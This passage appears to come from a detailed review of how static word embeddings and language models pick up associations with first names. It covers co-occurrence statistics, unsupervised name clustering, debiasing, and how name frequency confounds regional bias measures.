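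Apsel and Jones found the same pattern for Black-associated names, which had lower scores with both sets of words and a smaller margin between them. Their corpus is small enough for the rarity of a name to matter. They removed a name only if it never appeared, so a name that appeared once could stay on the list. They kept 39 names per group from the 1998 IAT, while Caliskan and colleagues kept 32, so at least seven of their Black names were ones that Caliskan and colleagues had dropped as too rare.

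Removing rare names causes a different problem, because the remaining names may be less distinctive than the ones that were lost. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) used a corpus of tweets that lacked some of the Black names, and only 20 names per group were left. The remaining list includes Jasmine and Jerome but not Lakisha, Latoya or Shaniqua.

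Zero counts probably don't explain the whole association. They pull a name's scores towards zero, so they can't easily explain why Black-associated names were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones in the second-order scores. The effect also appears in GloVe vectors trained on far more text. But zero counts could account for part of the first-order figures of 0.92, 0.82 and 0.63. One could test this by randomly deleting occurrences of the White-associated names until they were as rare as the Black-associated ones, then recalculating the effect sizes. Apsel and Jones don't report such a test.

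### Word counts and people's associations

Psychologists had used word counts to study the Implicit Association Test well before the WEAT. In *Modelling the IAT*, Lynott, Kansal and colleagues (2012) collected 16 published and unpublished IATs with 1,825 participants in total, on topics including race, gender, obesity, alcohol, and flowers and insects. For each test, they counted how often the category words appeared within a few words of the positive and negative words in more than a trillion tokens of web text from 2006. They then divided the count for the stereotypical pairings, such as "flower" with "nice" and "insect" with "horrible", by the count for the opposite pairings.

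This ratio accounted for about 61% of the variation in effect size across the 16 tests, or 60% using the logarithms of the counts. That is a strong relationship, but with so few tests, a rough 95% confidence interval for the figure runs from about 20% to 85%.

Lynott and colleagues suggest that the IAT measures shallow associations between words that people often encounter together, and may reveal little about their deeper beliefs. The correlation alone can't establish this because, as they acknowledge, people's biases could also be shaping the language. Nosek and Hansen (2008), in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, had already found evidence for the opposite view in seven studies with more than 107,000 participants. IAT results were related to people's knowledge of the attitudes common in their culture, but their self-reported attitudes accounted for this relationship.

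In *Are You What You Read*, Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019) later tested whether people who read different text also have different associations. They gave an IAT on immigration to readers of two British newspapers, the Daily Mail and the Guardian. Words about immigration had more negative associations in the Daily Mail's text, and its readers showed a larger bias against immigration. They report that other variables did not fully explain the difference between the readers. But people who already dislike immigration may choose a newspaper that agrees with them.

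The 2012 study counted the words near terms for categories rather than near first names, and the two can appear near very different words. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large dataset for training language models, includes an analysis of the words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". It reports that the average sentiment of these words was negative for every racial group and lowest for Black people, and that "unarmed" and "criminal" were among the words most characteristic of "black". The paper attributes this to news articles, which often use such phrases to describe suspects. Writers tend to mention race when they think it matters to the story, but they use names in all kinds of stories, including those about weddings and school prizes. This may be why Apsel and Jones found more pleasant than unpleasant words near names from both groups.

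### From counts to vectors

GloVe starts from a table of co-occurrence counts, so what its vectors contain has to come from that table and the way the algorithm compresses it. In the notation of Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, X_ij is the number of times word j appears near word i. The algorithm gives every word a main vector w and a context vector u, along with two single numbers, b and c, which mostly absorb how common the words are. It then looks for values that minimise

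J = Σ f(X_ij) × (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

The expression in brackets is zero when the two vectors reproduce the logarithm of the count exactly. The weight f(X_ij) is (X_ij/100)^0.75 for counts below 100, and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that co-occurs once therefore has a weight of about 0.03, so GloVe gives little importance to single co-occurrences like the one that produced a PMI of 3.3 in the example above. Pairs that never co-occur, which make up between 75% and 95% of the table, have a weight of zero, so GloVe skips them.

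Levy and Goldberg showed that training word2vec on real neighbours and random words is roughly equivalent to using a table of neighbour counts, although word2vec never builds one. Their proof covers skip-gram, the version that predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself.

The argument is easiest to follow with the name that appeared in 1,000 windows and met "wonderful" 8 times, when chance predicted 2. Suppose that the algorithm draws k = 5 random words for every real neighbour. By the end it has met the pair 8 times as a real example and, on average, 5 × 2 = 10 times as a random one. The best probability it can give to the pair being real is therefore 8/18, or about 44%. Skip-gram calculates this probability from the dot product x of the two vectors, as 1/(1 + e^−x), which equals 8/18 when e^x = 8/10. In general,

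w · u = log [ actual count / (k × expected count) ] = PMI − log k

The dot product that skip-gram aims for is thus the PMI, lowered by the same amount for every pair. (The logarithm here is natural, but this only changes the scale.)

The result holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair separately, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion pairs. With 500 numbers in each vector, the embedding has about one number for every 190 pairs, so it fits the frequent pairs more accurately than the rare ones. The embedding can't store each name's neighbours separately, so names with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

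Training can also produce associations that aren't in the text. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's frequency the same. In vectors trained on the shuffled text, frequent words still came out as male on average, and with GloVe rare words came out as female. PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency. The researchers suggest that the vectors reflect the difference in frequency between the gendered words themselves, since "he" appears 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. They expect the same problem with other word lists whose frequencies differ. If so, two groups of names could get different WEAT scores partly because one group is rarer.

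### Associations with words a name never appeared beside

Suppose that no one has ever written the invented name Tavrin near the word "nurse". Their PPMI is zero, but both have PPMI values with other words:

| | ward | patients | guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavrin | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| nurse | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| singer | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The cosine similarity is 0.99 between Tavrin and "nurse" and 0.14 between Tavrin and "singer". A real embedding does something similar with thousands of columns. GloVe doesn't train on the pair Tavrin and "nurse" because their count is zero, so how closely their vectors match depends on everything else the algorithm has learned about the two words. A word's final GloVe vector is usually the sum of its main vector and its context vector. Apsel and Jones point out that similarities between these summed vectors combine first-order and second-order association, so a WEAT on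 them can't separate the two.

A name can become associated with unpleasant words in the same way. If a rare name appears mostly in local crime reports, near words such as "deputies" and "arraigned", its vector may end up close to "jail" even if "jail" never appears near the name in those reports. The person with that name might be the victim, a witness or the reporter.

In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) consider this kind of indirect association a flaw. They identified which shared neighbours pull occupations towards the female or male side of an embedding. The words pulling "nurse" towards the female side included "midwife" and "matron", while those pulling "CEO" towards the male side included "billionaire" and "banker", which have more to do with money than gender. When they counted only direct associations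 with gendered words, the results matched the actual share of women in each occupation more closely.

But direct association works poorly without enough text. Valentini and colleagues note that second-order measures can cope with sparse data because they can use synonyms, which matters a great deal for rare names. An embedding may correctly place Siobhan among women's names because the name appears near "actress" and "sisters", even if "she" seldom falls within the window.

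Direct counts can also contain indirect associations. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, imagine a corpus in which "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and in which writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, "handsome" would appear near it only six-sevenths as often, so part of the association between the two words comes from gender. In the same way, a word that appears unusually often near a name may reflect the gender, age or occupation of the people who have that name more than what writers think of the name.

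### Tracing an association to particular articles

An embedding depends on counts summed over documents, so researchers can ask which documents are responsible for an association. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* for 1.4 million New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007. They looked at a gender WEAT in which science words are closer than arts words to male words, with an effect size of 1.14.

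Brunet and colleagues estimated how much the effect size would change if a given article were removed from the training data. Retraining the embedding 1.4 million times, leaving out one article each time, would be impractical. Instead, they subtracted each article's counts from the co-occurrence table and estimated how the vectors would change. They treated the context vectors as fixed, so that each word's new vector depended only on its own row of the table. This meant they only had to recalculate the vectors of words on the WEAT lists that appeared in the article.

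To check the estimates, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of articles and trained new embeddings without them. The predicted and actual effect sizes agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). Most articles made hardly any difference, but removing the 1,000 that contributed most to the effect, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed it. The researchers used GloVe to choose which articles to remove, but removing 10,000 of them also reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11.

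The influence of many of these articles is easy to explain. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association between men and science, and an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles, however, contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms together with some of the gendered words. Indirect association therefore affects a trained embedding, and a search for direct co-occurrences alone would miss these articles. Brunet and colleagues tried choosing articles by how much they changed a WEAT calculated from PPMI values. In a smaller corpus from Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles chosen this way reduced the effect in GloVe by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten chosen by their own method.

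Brunet and colleagues didn't test first names, but their finding about rare words matters for names. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets, and the rarer a word was, the more its position changed when the researchers removed articles. Distinctive first names can be rarer still. If a newspaper has mentioned only a few people called Lakisha, one person's long trial or successful career in sport could determine much of what an embedding trained on that newspaper associates with the name.

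### Counts and language models

Language models learn from the same kind of text, and the probabilities they assign to sentences also follow word counts. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as two that describe Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. They calculated whether "Italy" had a higher PMI with "lazy" or with "diligent" in samples of the training text of two small language models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They compared this with which sentence each model assigned a higher probability.

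The correlation was absent at the start of training and became consistently significant by step 2,000, while the models were also rapidly getting better at predicting ordinary text. In OLMo 2, it largely survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Yahia and colleagues controlled for word frequency and sentence length but didn't change the training text, so they can't rule out that something else caused the correlation. Their sentences also mostly concern groups and occupations, and a first name indicates a group less directly than a word like "Italy" does.

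*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern for facts. It examined how simply a model represents relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. The number of times the two appeared together in the training text predicted this better (a correlation of 0.82) than the number of times either one appeared (0.66 and 0.59).

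## Sorting names by their vectors without group labels

The tests described so far use names that people have already labelled by group and words they have already labelled as pleasant or unpleasant. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, gave an algorithm only an embedding and a long list of American first names, with no information about who has them. The algorithm sorted the names into groups, sorted ordinary words into topics, and picked the words in each topic most closely associated with each group of names.

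### From a list of names to 12 clusters

Swinger and colleagues took the names from Social Security records of births between 1938 and 2017. They used every name with at least 1,000 births and counted each name once, however common it was. These names cover more than 99% of the people in the data.

As in the 2017 study, the researchers removed names that usually mean something else in text, such as May and Virginia. They trained a simple classifier to tell the names from an equal number of other common words, then dropped the 20% of names that looked least like names. About 6,300 names remained in word2vec.

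The algorithm then grouped the name vectors by k-means clustering. This method starts with 12 points among the vectors, assigns each name to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its names, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It uses only the positions of the vectors. The same method sorted 30,000 frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 categories, which turned out to cover topics such as food, family, occupations and sport.

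### Choosing the words and testing them

Within a category, the algorithm first assigns each word to the closest name cluster, so no word can appear under two clusters. It then gives the word a score:

score = (x − μ) · (w − a)

Here x is the average vector of the names in the cluster, μ is the average over all 12 clusters, w is the word's vector and a is the average vector of the word's category, such as food. Subtracting the averages removes what all names share and what all food words share. "Kosher" therefore scores highly for a cluster if it differs from the average food word in the same direction as the cluster's names differ from the average name. The algorithm keeps the three words with the highest scores. For two groups of names of equal size, the sum of the average scores is proportional to the WEAT test statistic.

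A category contains about 470 words on average, or 39 per cluster, and the best three of 39 would look fairly good even if names and words were unrelated. Swinger and colleagues therefore compared each result with those from 10,000 random rotations, which turn all the word vectors together and leave the name vectors in place. A rotation removes any relationship between names and words, but keeps the words' positions relative to each other and the names' positions relative to each other. After each rotation, the algorithm chooses the best three words again. The p-value is roughly the share of rotations that produce a score at least as high as the real one.

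With 12 clusters and 64 categories, the researchers had 768 such p-values, and about 38 would fall below 0.05 by chance. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the associations reported as significant are false. They found 235 significant associations in word2vec, 160 in fastText (a later embedding trained on web text) and 442 in GloVe.

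A significant result shows that the names and words are aligned, but not why. Valentini and colleagues cite earlier work that found common and rare words in different regions of an embedding. If a cluster of rare names is close to some rare words only because both are rare, the rotations will destroy that alignment too, and the result will look like a real association.

### The clusters

Swinger and colleagues added statistics on gender, birth year and race only after the clustering. The table shows eight of the 12 word2vec clusters:

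| Examples | Names | Female | Mean birth year | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | 845 | 98% | 1968 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 84% |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | 697 | 89% | 1978 | 48% | 3% | 1% | 47% |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 895 | 78% | 1993 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 317 | 65% | 1991 | 7% | 4% | 32% | 56% |
| Miguel, Deisy, Emilio | 582 | 56% | 1986 | 2% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
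| Yael, Moses, Shai | 125 | 40% | 1989 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | 398 | 5% | 1984 | 32% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred | 499 | 4% | 1976 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 86% |

Across the clusters, the share of women ranges from 4% to 98%, the share of Hispanic people from 1% to 70%, and the mean birth year from 1968 to 1993. If the vectors contained no demographic information, these figures would be about the same in every cluster.

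The cluster with Yael and Shai consists of evidently Israeli names. Nobody specified this group in advance, and it would not have stood out in the racial statistics, because at 79% White it looks much like several other clusters. In *What are the biases in my data?*, a Microsoft blog post about the work, one of the researchers recalls being surprised to find the names of several family members in the cluster.

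The results for race are less uniform than those for gender. Swinger and colleagues write that the clusters captured race in all three embeddings, but in GloVe no cluster is more than 15% Black. GloVe did separate Hispanic names, with one cluster that is 67% Hispanic. In fastText, Hispanic women's and men's names form two clusters, one 93% female and the other 2% female, while word2vec puts them in one cluster. Only word2vec has the Israeli cluster; in GloVe, Yair is in a cluster with Amina and Rani.

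### The words near each cluster

Many of the associations in word2vec have innocent explanations. The words for the Kayla cluster include "eighth grade" and "sophomore". The embedding dates from 2013 and was trained on news articles, so many people with these names were at school when journalists wrote about them. The words for the Yael cluster include "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel" from the food category, and "rabbis" and "synagogue" from the religion category.

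Other associations are more troubling. The words for the Dashaun cluster include three phrases for robbery and assault, and those for the Marquisha cluster include phrases about murder charges and probation. For the Miguel cluster, the algorithm selected words about illegal immigration, deportation and drug trafficking. FastText associated a cluster that includes Ahmed and Yasmin with "jihad" and "militants". Some of the words were slurs about race, sexuality, transgender people or mental disability, and some women's names were associated with sexualised words.

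Swinger and colleagues describe the clusters with American statistics, but the news articles also covered people in other countries. The words for the Kamal cluster include "lakhs" (an Indian unit of 100,000), "rupees" and several cricket terms. These come from news about South Asia and have little to do with the Americans called Kamal or Rohan that the 32% and 56% in the table refer to. The Yael cluster is associated with "shekels" and "intifada". An American with one of these names gets associations from reporting on another country.

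### Whether people recognise the associations

Swinger and colleagues also used workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check whether the associations match common stereotypes. In pilot experiments, many workers didn't know the names, so the researchers began with an exam in which each worker sorted 36 names, three from each cluster, into 12 groups. Only the 37% who got more than half right could continue.

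For each embedding, the researchers took the 12 categories with the strongest associations. At least 18 workers per category matched the sets of three words to the name groups, each represented by five names. They matched them according to society's stereotypes, regardless of their own beliefs, and earned a bonus for agreeing with most of the other workers. The researchers chose this task over showing workers each association and asking whether it was a stereotype because they worried that people can justify almost any pairing once they have seen it, even one between a group and the colour red.

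Workers had about eight name groups to choose from on average, so guessing would be right about 12% of the time. Their most common choice agreed with the algorithm for 65% of the associations:

| Embedding | Significant associations | Matched by workers | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

For the last column, a separate group of 13 to 15 workers rated the matched associations for political incorrectness on a scale from 1 to 7.

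The 65% is far above chance, but it doesn't measure how many associations are prejudices, because people can match "herself" and "moms" to a group of women's names, or "kosher" to Yael, without any stereotype. The exam also selected people who already knew what kinds of names belong together. The figures cover only the strongest categories, so the remaining associations may be harder to recognise. GloVe had the most statistically significant associations and the fewest matches, which suggests that many such associations don't correspond to anything people believe.

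### What the missing labels add

Any test that uses hand-picked word lists might have given a different answer with different lists. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) point out in *Bad Seeds* that researchers have little guidance on how to choose them. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) give an extreme example in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. The word "door" is more male than "curtain" when measured with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when measured with "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size of 2, because a WEAT that compares two single words always gives 2 or −2.

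Swinger and colleagues could not have tuned the name groups in this way, because the algorithm formed them before anyone looked at gender or race. The clusters are therefore stronger evidence of incidental learning than the 2017 test, in which Caliskan and colleagues showed that White-associated and Black-associated names differ on a scale the researchers had chosen. The clusters show that gender, ethnicity and age are among the main ways name vectors differ. The crime words are also more informative than a low pleasantness score, because the algorithm could have returned any of 30,000 words and nobody had suggested these.

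Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained a similar result in *What's in a Name?* (2019), using fastText vectors for names in a collection of online biographies. Six of their 12 clusters contained mostly White names and three mostly non-White names, although they averaged each person's first-name and last-name vectors. Their result isn't fully independent support, because the two teams shared members and the second team also inferred race from names.

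The method still involves choices. Swinger and colleagues chose 12 clusters, but more clusters give finer distinctions, so no number is correct. They also counted each name once. When they instead sampled names in proportion to how many people have them, the clusters mostly split by gender and age, and one could consist entirely of people called Michael.

Even when the researchers used many clusters, no cluster of first names represented Asian Americans well. When they used surnames instead, a largely Asian cluster appeared that included Yu, Feng and Nakamura. They suggest this is due to naming practices, since many Asian Americans may have first names that are also common in other groups. The lack of a first-name cluster for a group is therefore not evidence that the group has no associations.

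The cluster labels are also interpretations. The algorithm outputs 398 names, including Dashaun and Marlon, and a person interprets them as Black men's names. According to the statistics, 59% of the people with these names are White, so the cluster would count as White under the majority rule that Wolfe and Caliskan used. It is tempting to label it Black because its share of Black people is far higher than that of most other clusters. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys the systematic errors that arise when researchers infer social groups from names. An association also describes the cluster's average, so it may not hold for every name in the cluster.

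Later methods have kept the open-ended search but brought back some prior choices. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) fixed the groups of names in advance, but not the words associated with them. It gave a version of the language model BERT multiple-choice questions about a person, with automatically generated wrong answers, and changed the person's name. Wrong answers containing "violent" or "dead" misled the model about 4% more often, in relative terms, when the person had a Black woman's name than when she had a White woman's name. The method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) clusters the inputs of a task, such as résumés, asks a language model which features might affect decisions, and tests each suggestion. This can find influences that nobody listed in advance, including the racial associations of names, but only if the language model suggests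 them.

### The embedding "debiased" for gender

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) altered word2vec to remove gender associations from words such as "nurse". Swinger and colleagues also ran the algorithm on this altered version. The names still clustered partly by gender. One cluster, which included Denise and Audrey, was 99% female, and another, which included Brian and Matthew, was 5% female. But the clusters in between were more mixed than before.

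The most male and most female clusters had far fewer significant associations in the altered embedding than in the original. In the original, the Keith cluster had associations in five of the 12 strongest categories and the Janice cluster in nine. In the altered embedding, the Brian cluster had none and the Denise cluster had two.

Removing gender associations did not remove racial ones. In the original embedding, one cluster of mostly women's names was 48% Black and one of mostly men's names was 32% Black. In the altered embedding, names such as Shaneka and Dondre share a cluster that is 49% female and 49% Black. The three phrases for robbery and assault that the algorithm had chosen for the Dashaun cluster are now associated with this mixed cluster, including its women's names.

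Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, explain why groups can remain after this alteration. It changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but leaves "nurse" close to "receptionist" and other words with similar associations. They sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into two clusters, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9% accuracy before the alteration and 92.5% after it. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that such a method can only guarantee that a word is neutral between the paired words used to define gender. For example, a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman".

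### Why deleting names may leave proxies

An employer could try to avoid these associations by deleting names from résumés before a program compares the résumés with job descriptions. Swinger and colleagues argue that other words could then act as proxies, carrying some of the same information about gender or race. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A program that uses these vectors could therefore rate two applicants differently for the same job because of the sports they played at school, even with their names removed.

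To find out how common this is, the researchers took pairs of name clusters and pairs of categories with significant associations in all four combinations. For example, the Amanda cluster (98% female) is associated with words like "hostess" in one category and "volleyball" in another, while the Dashaun cluster is associated with words like "cab driver" and "cornerback". In each category, the researchers subtracted the average vector of the second cluster's words from that of the first cluster's words, then checked whether the two differences had a positive dot product. If so, the embedding matches the words across categories as the names did, without using any names in the calculation. This was the case for 99% of 2,713 combinations in word2vec, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe.

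Unrelated differences would agree half of the time, but agreement was likely here because the algorithm had chosen all these words for lying in the same directions as the names. For example, if two vectors of 300 numbers each have a cosine of 0.3 with a third and are otherwise random, their dot product is positive about 96% of the time. The 99% agreement therefore confirms that ordinary words carry some of the information that separates the names, but it doesn't show that they carry much, since even a tiny positive value counts as agreement.

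Some of the combinations are also harmless. Swinger and colleagues note that "volunteer" is closer to "volunteers" than to "recruits" because of what the words mean. Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to measure how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, by removing the gender component from both vectors and calculating how far the similarity falls. By this measure, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist" and almost none of the similarity between "softball" and "pitcher".

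## When rare names look disliked: tweets from 214 American cities

Swinger and colleagues studied each embedding by itself, but social scientists also compare WEAT scores across embeddings trained on text from different places, periods or newspapers, hoping to learn where writers are more prejudiced. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, did this with tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. The scores correlated with local racial attitudes, but the correlations shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for how often people in each area wrote Black-associated names. This is the main challenge to reading name associations as attitudes, since it suggests that a name can look disliked only because it is rare.

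### An embedding for each area

Van Loon and colleagues started with a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014 and assigned each to a metropolitan area by its coordinates or the location on the user's profile. They removed retweets to keep only what residents had written themselves, and they dropped areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets. This left 1.12 billion tweets.

The median area had only about 615,000 tweets, too few to train a good embedding from scratch. The researchers therefore trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets, drawn equally from each area. They then made a copy for each area and trained it further on 500,000 local tweets. They ran a WEAT on each copy, using the White-associated and Black-associated names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study, except for any names or words too rare for the shared model. They did all this five times and averaged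 the results.

Even so, 500,000 tweets are not much text. Tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, so together they contain fewer than 15 million words. Rare names may have distorted Apsel and Jones's counts in a corpus more than four times as large.

The researchers compared the WEAT scores with five other measures. The first two were the average result of people who took an online IAT with Black and White faces, and how much more warmly those people said they felt towards White people than Black people. The next two were opposition to affirmative action and scores on a racial resentment scale among the White respondents to a national survey. The fifth was residential segregation, the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread.

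### What the scores predicted

The table shows how strongly the WEAT score predicts each measure, first alone and then with different controls. The first row gives ordinary correlations, and asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05. The "Black name share" is the percentage of test-name occurrences in an area's tweets that are Black-associated names.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
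|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black population share | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black name share | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores had more implicit bias, but the correlation was a modest 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between areas. It hardly changed when the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population size and density, rural households and region. But controlling for the Black share of the population halved it to 0.12, and controlling for the Black name share reduced it to 0.06.

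Three of the five correlations had an unexpected sign from the start. Areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. If the scores measured prejudice, it would be hard to explain why they rose with two measures of it and fell with two others.

The racial make-up of the areas could explain both signs. In a preprint of the study, van Loon and colleagues report that the Black population share accounts for over half of the variation in the Black name share, so if the WEAT score is high where Black-associated names are rare, it is also high where few Black people live. The IAT averages would tend to be higher there too, whatever White residents think, because they include Black participants, who on average show a weaker preference for White people than White participants do, or none. The two survey measures leave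 out Black respondents, so they don't rise in this way. White resentment may well be stronger where more Black people live.

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all of the correlations. This is convincing for implicit bias but not for segregation, where controlling for name frequency only weakens the correlation from −0.19 to −0.12. The standard controls also weaken it to −0.12, and that estimate is still significant. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate that controls for name frequency includes zero, so it must also extend to about −0.24. That range includes the original −0.19, so the data are compatible with name frequency explaining none of the correlation with segregation.

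### How rarity could look like dislike

The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. People use positive words more often than negative ones.
2. Embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency close together.
3. Common names therefore end up closer to positive words, and rare names closer to negative ones, whatever people write about their bearers.

For example, suppose all pleasant words are common, all unpleasant words are rare, and people write about all names in the same way. Suppose training gives two common words a cosine of 0.3 and any other pair 0.1. A common name then scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a rare name scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The WEAT compares these scores, so the rare name looks disliked.

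There is good evidence that embeddings encode word frequency. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen in word2vec. All vectors start near the origin, and training moves a word's vector when the word comes up in the text. Common words come up more often, and their vectors moved about twice as far on average as those of rare words. More than 90% of rare words' nearest neighbours were also rare, but chance alone would give about 80%, because the paper counted 80% of the vocabulary as rare.

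Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found that common words had similar vectors in word2vec, GloVe and fastText, even after training on shuffled Wikipedia text. In word2vec, however, the vectors of rare words were spread out. If the same holds for the version of word2vec that van Loon and colleagues used, rare names lack the pull towards common pleasant words that common names have, as in the example above, but they don't move towards rare unpleasant words. Lacking that pull would be enough to make rare names look less pleasant than common ones on a relative test like the WEAT.

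Valentini and colleagues also showed that changing a word's frequency can reverse a measured association. They randomly removed sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word appeared 10,000 times instead of nearly 12 million, while "she" stayed above 3 million. The remaining sentences used "he" in the same way as before. Yet in GloVe, "war" and "battle" now looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" looked more male than "wrestler", because common words had moved towards "she", now the more common pronoun, and rare words towards "he". The researchers found similar effects for "African" and "European" and for "rich" and "poor", though they didn't test names.

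Frequency can also affect a WEAT through the lengths of the vectors. Common words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a name's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "love" and "filth", whose vectors have lengths 5 and 4. The cosines are 0.20 and 0.25, so the name looks closer to "filth". Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for this reason, a WEAT with one word on each side scores an unbiased word as neutral only if the two attribute words are equally common. They warn that this is harder to ensure for pleasant and unpleasant words than for natural pairs such as "man" and "woman".

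### Are positive words really more common?

The evidence for the first step is weaker, because only one of the two studies that Van Loon and colleagues cite clearly supports it. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, combined people's ratings of 1,034 English words with the words' frequencies on the web. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating was close to neutral, at 0.05, when every word counted equally, but 0.31 when words were weighted by frequency.

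The other study, *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* by Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), covered about 10,000 common words in each of ten languages. It found that more words are positive than negative, but that common words are hardly more positive than rare ones. *Positivity of the English language* by Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011) had found much the same on Twitter, where 72% of the 5,000 most common words were positive. Average happiness fell by only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 9 between the most common and the least common of these words.

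Garcia and colleagues argue that online raters tend to give agreeable answers, which would make language look too positive. In *Reply to Garcia et al.*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) object that word lists compiled by experts don't represent ordinary language, and that the link between a word's happiness and its frequency depends on how one measures frequency. In their analysis of Google Books, common words are slightly happier by both measures. The correlation is 0.105 on a logarithmic scale, using a list they consider unsuitable, and about 0.04 by rank, which they prefer.

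However, a WEAT uses particular lists of words, so the mechanism can work even if positive words in general are no more common than negative ones. It can work if listed words such as "love", "happy" and "family" appear in tweets much more often than "filth", "agony" and "vomit". Counting the words from both lists in the tweets would show whether the positive ones are much more common.

### How far the objection reaches

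The study seriously undermines comparisons between places if the names are more common in one than in the other. For example, a higher score in Portland than in Atlanta might only mean that people in Portland tweet Black-associated names less often. Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because names go in and out of fashion and newspapers change whom they write about.

Van Loon and colleagues call the anti-Black bias in their scores "a complete methodological artifact". Their regressions can't establish this, because name frequency may be correlated with real differences in what people write. Black residents of areas with large Black populations may often mention Black-associated names when they tweet to friends or congratulate relatives. Elsewhere, more of the tweets with these names may be about crime reports or celebrities. The names' embeddings would then be closer to pleasant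 words in areas with many Black residents, and controlling for frequency would remove this real difference along with any artefact. Shuffling each area's tweets and retraining the models would leave only the artefact.

The objection is also weaker for associations within a single embedding. The names in the 2017 test differed in frequency, which may have contributed to their scores. But frequency can't explain why Swinger and colleagues found "kosher" near Yael and "rupees" near Kamal, since many other words are just as common. Nor can it easily explain why direct counts predict the gender of shared names about as well as embeddings do. And in the GloVe vectors that Sutton and colleagues tested, the Black-associated names were not on the negative side.

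An association can do harm even if it is an artefact of how often a name appears. The film-rating program imagined in the 2016 draft might mark down a review that mentions Lakisha only because the name is rare. The frequency explanation changes what we can conclude about the people who wrote the training text, but it doesn't raise the rating.

### Remedies

Van Loon and colleagues recommend either controlling for the relative frequency of the names or using embeddings that don't encode frequency. The control is easy to apply, but it needs scores from many bodies of text, so it can't correct a single WEAT. Their long list of standard controls missed the problem, which is worrying because other distortions that nobody has thought to measure could be missed in the same way.

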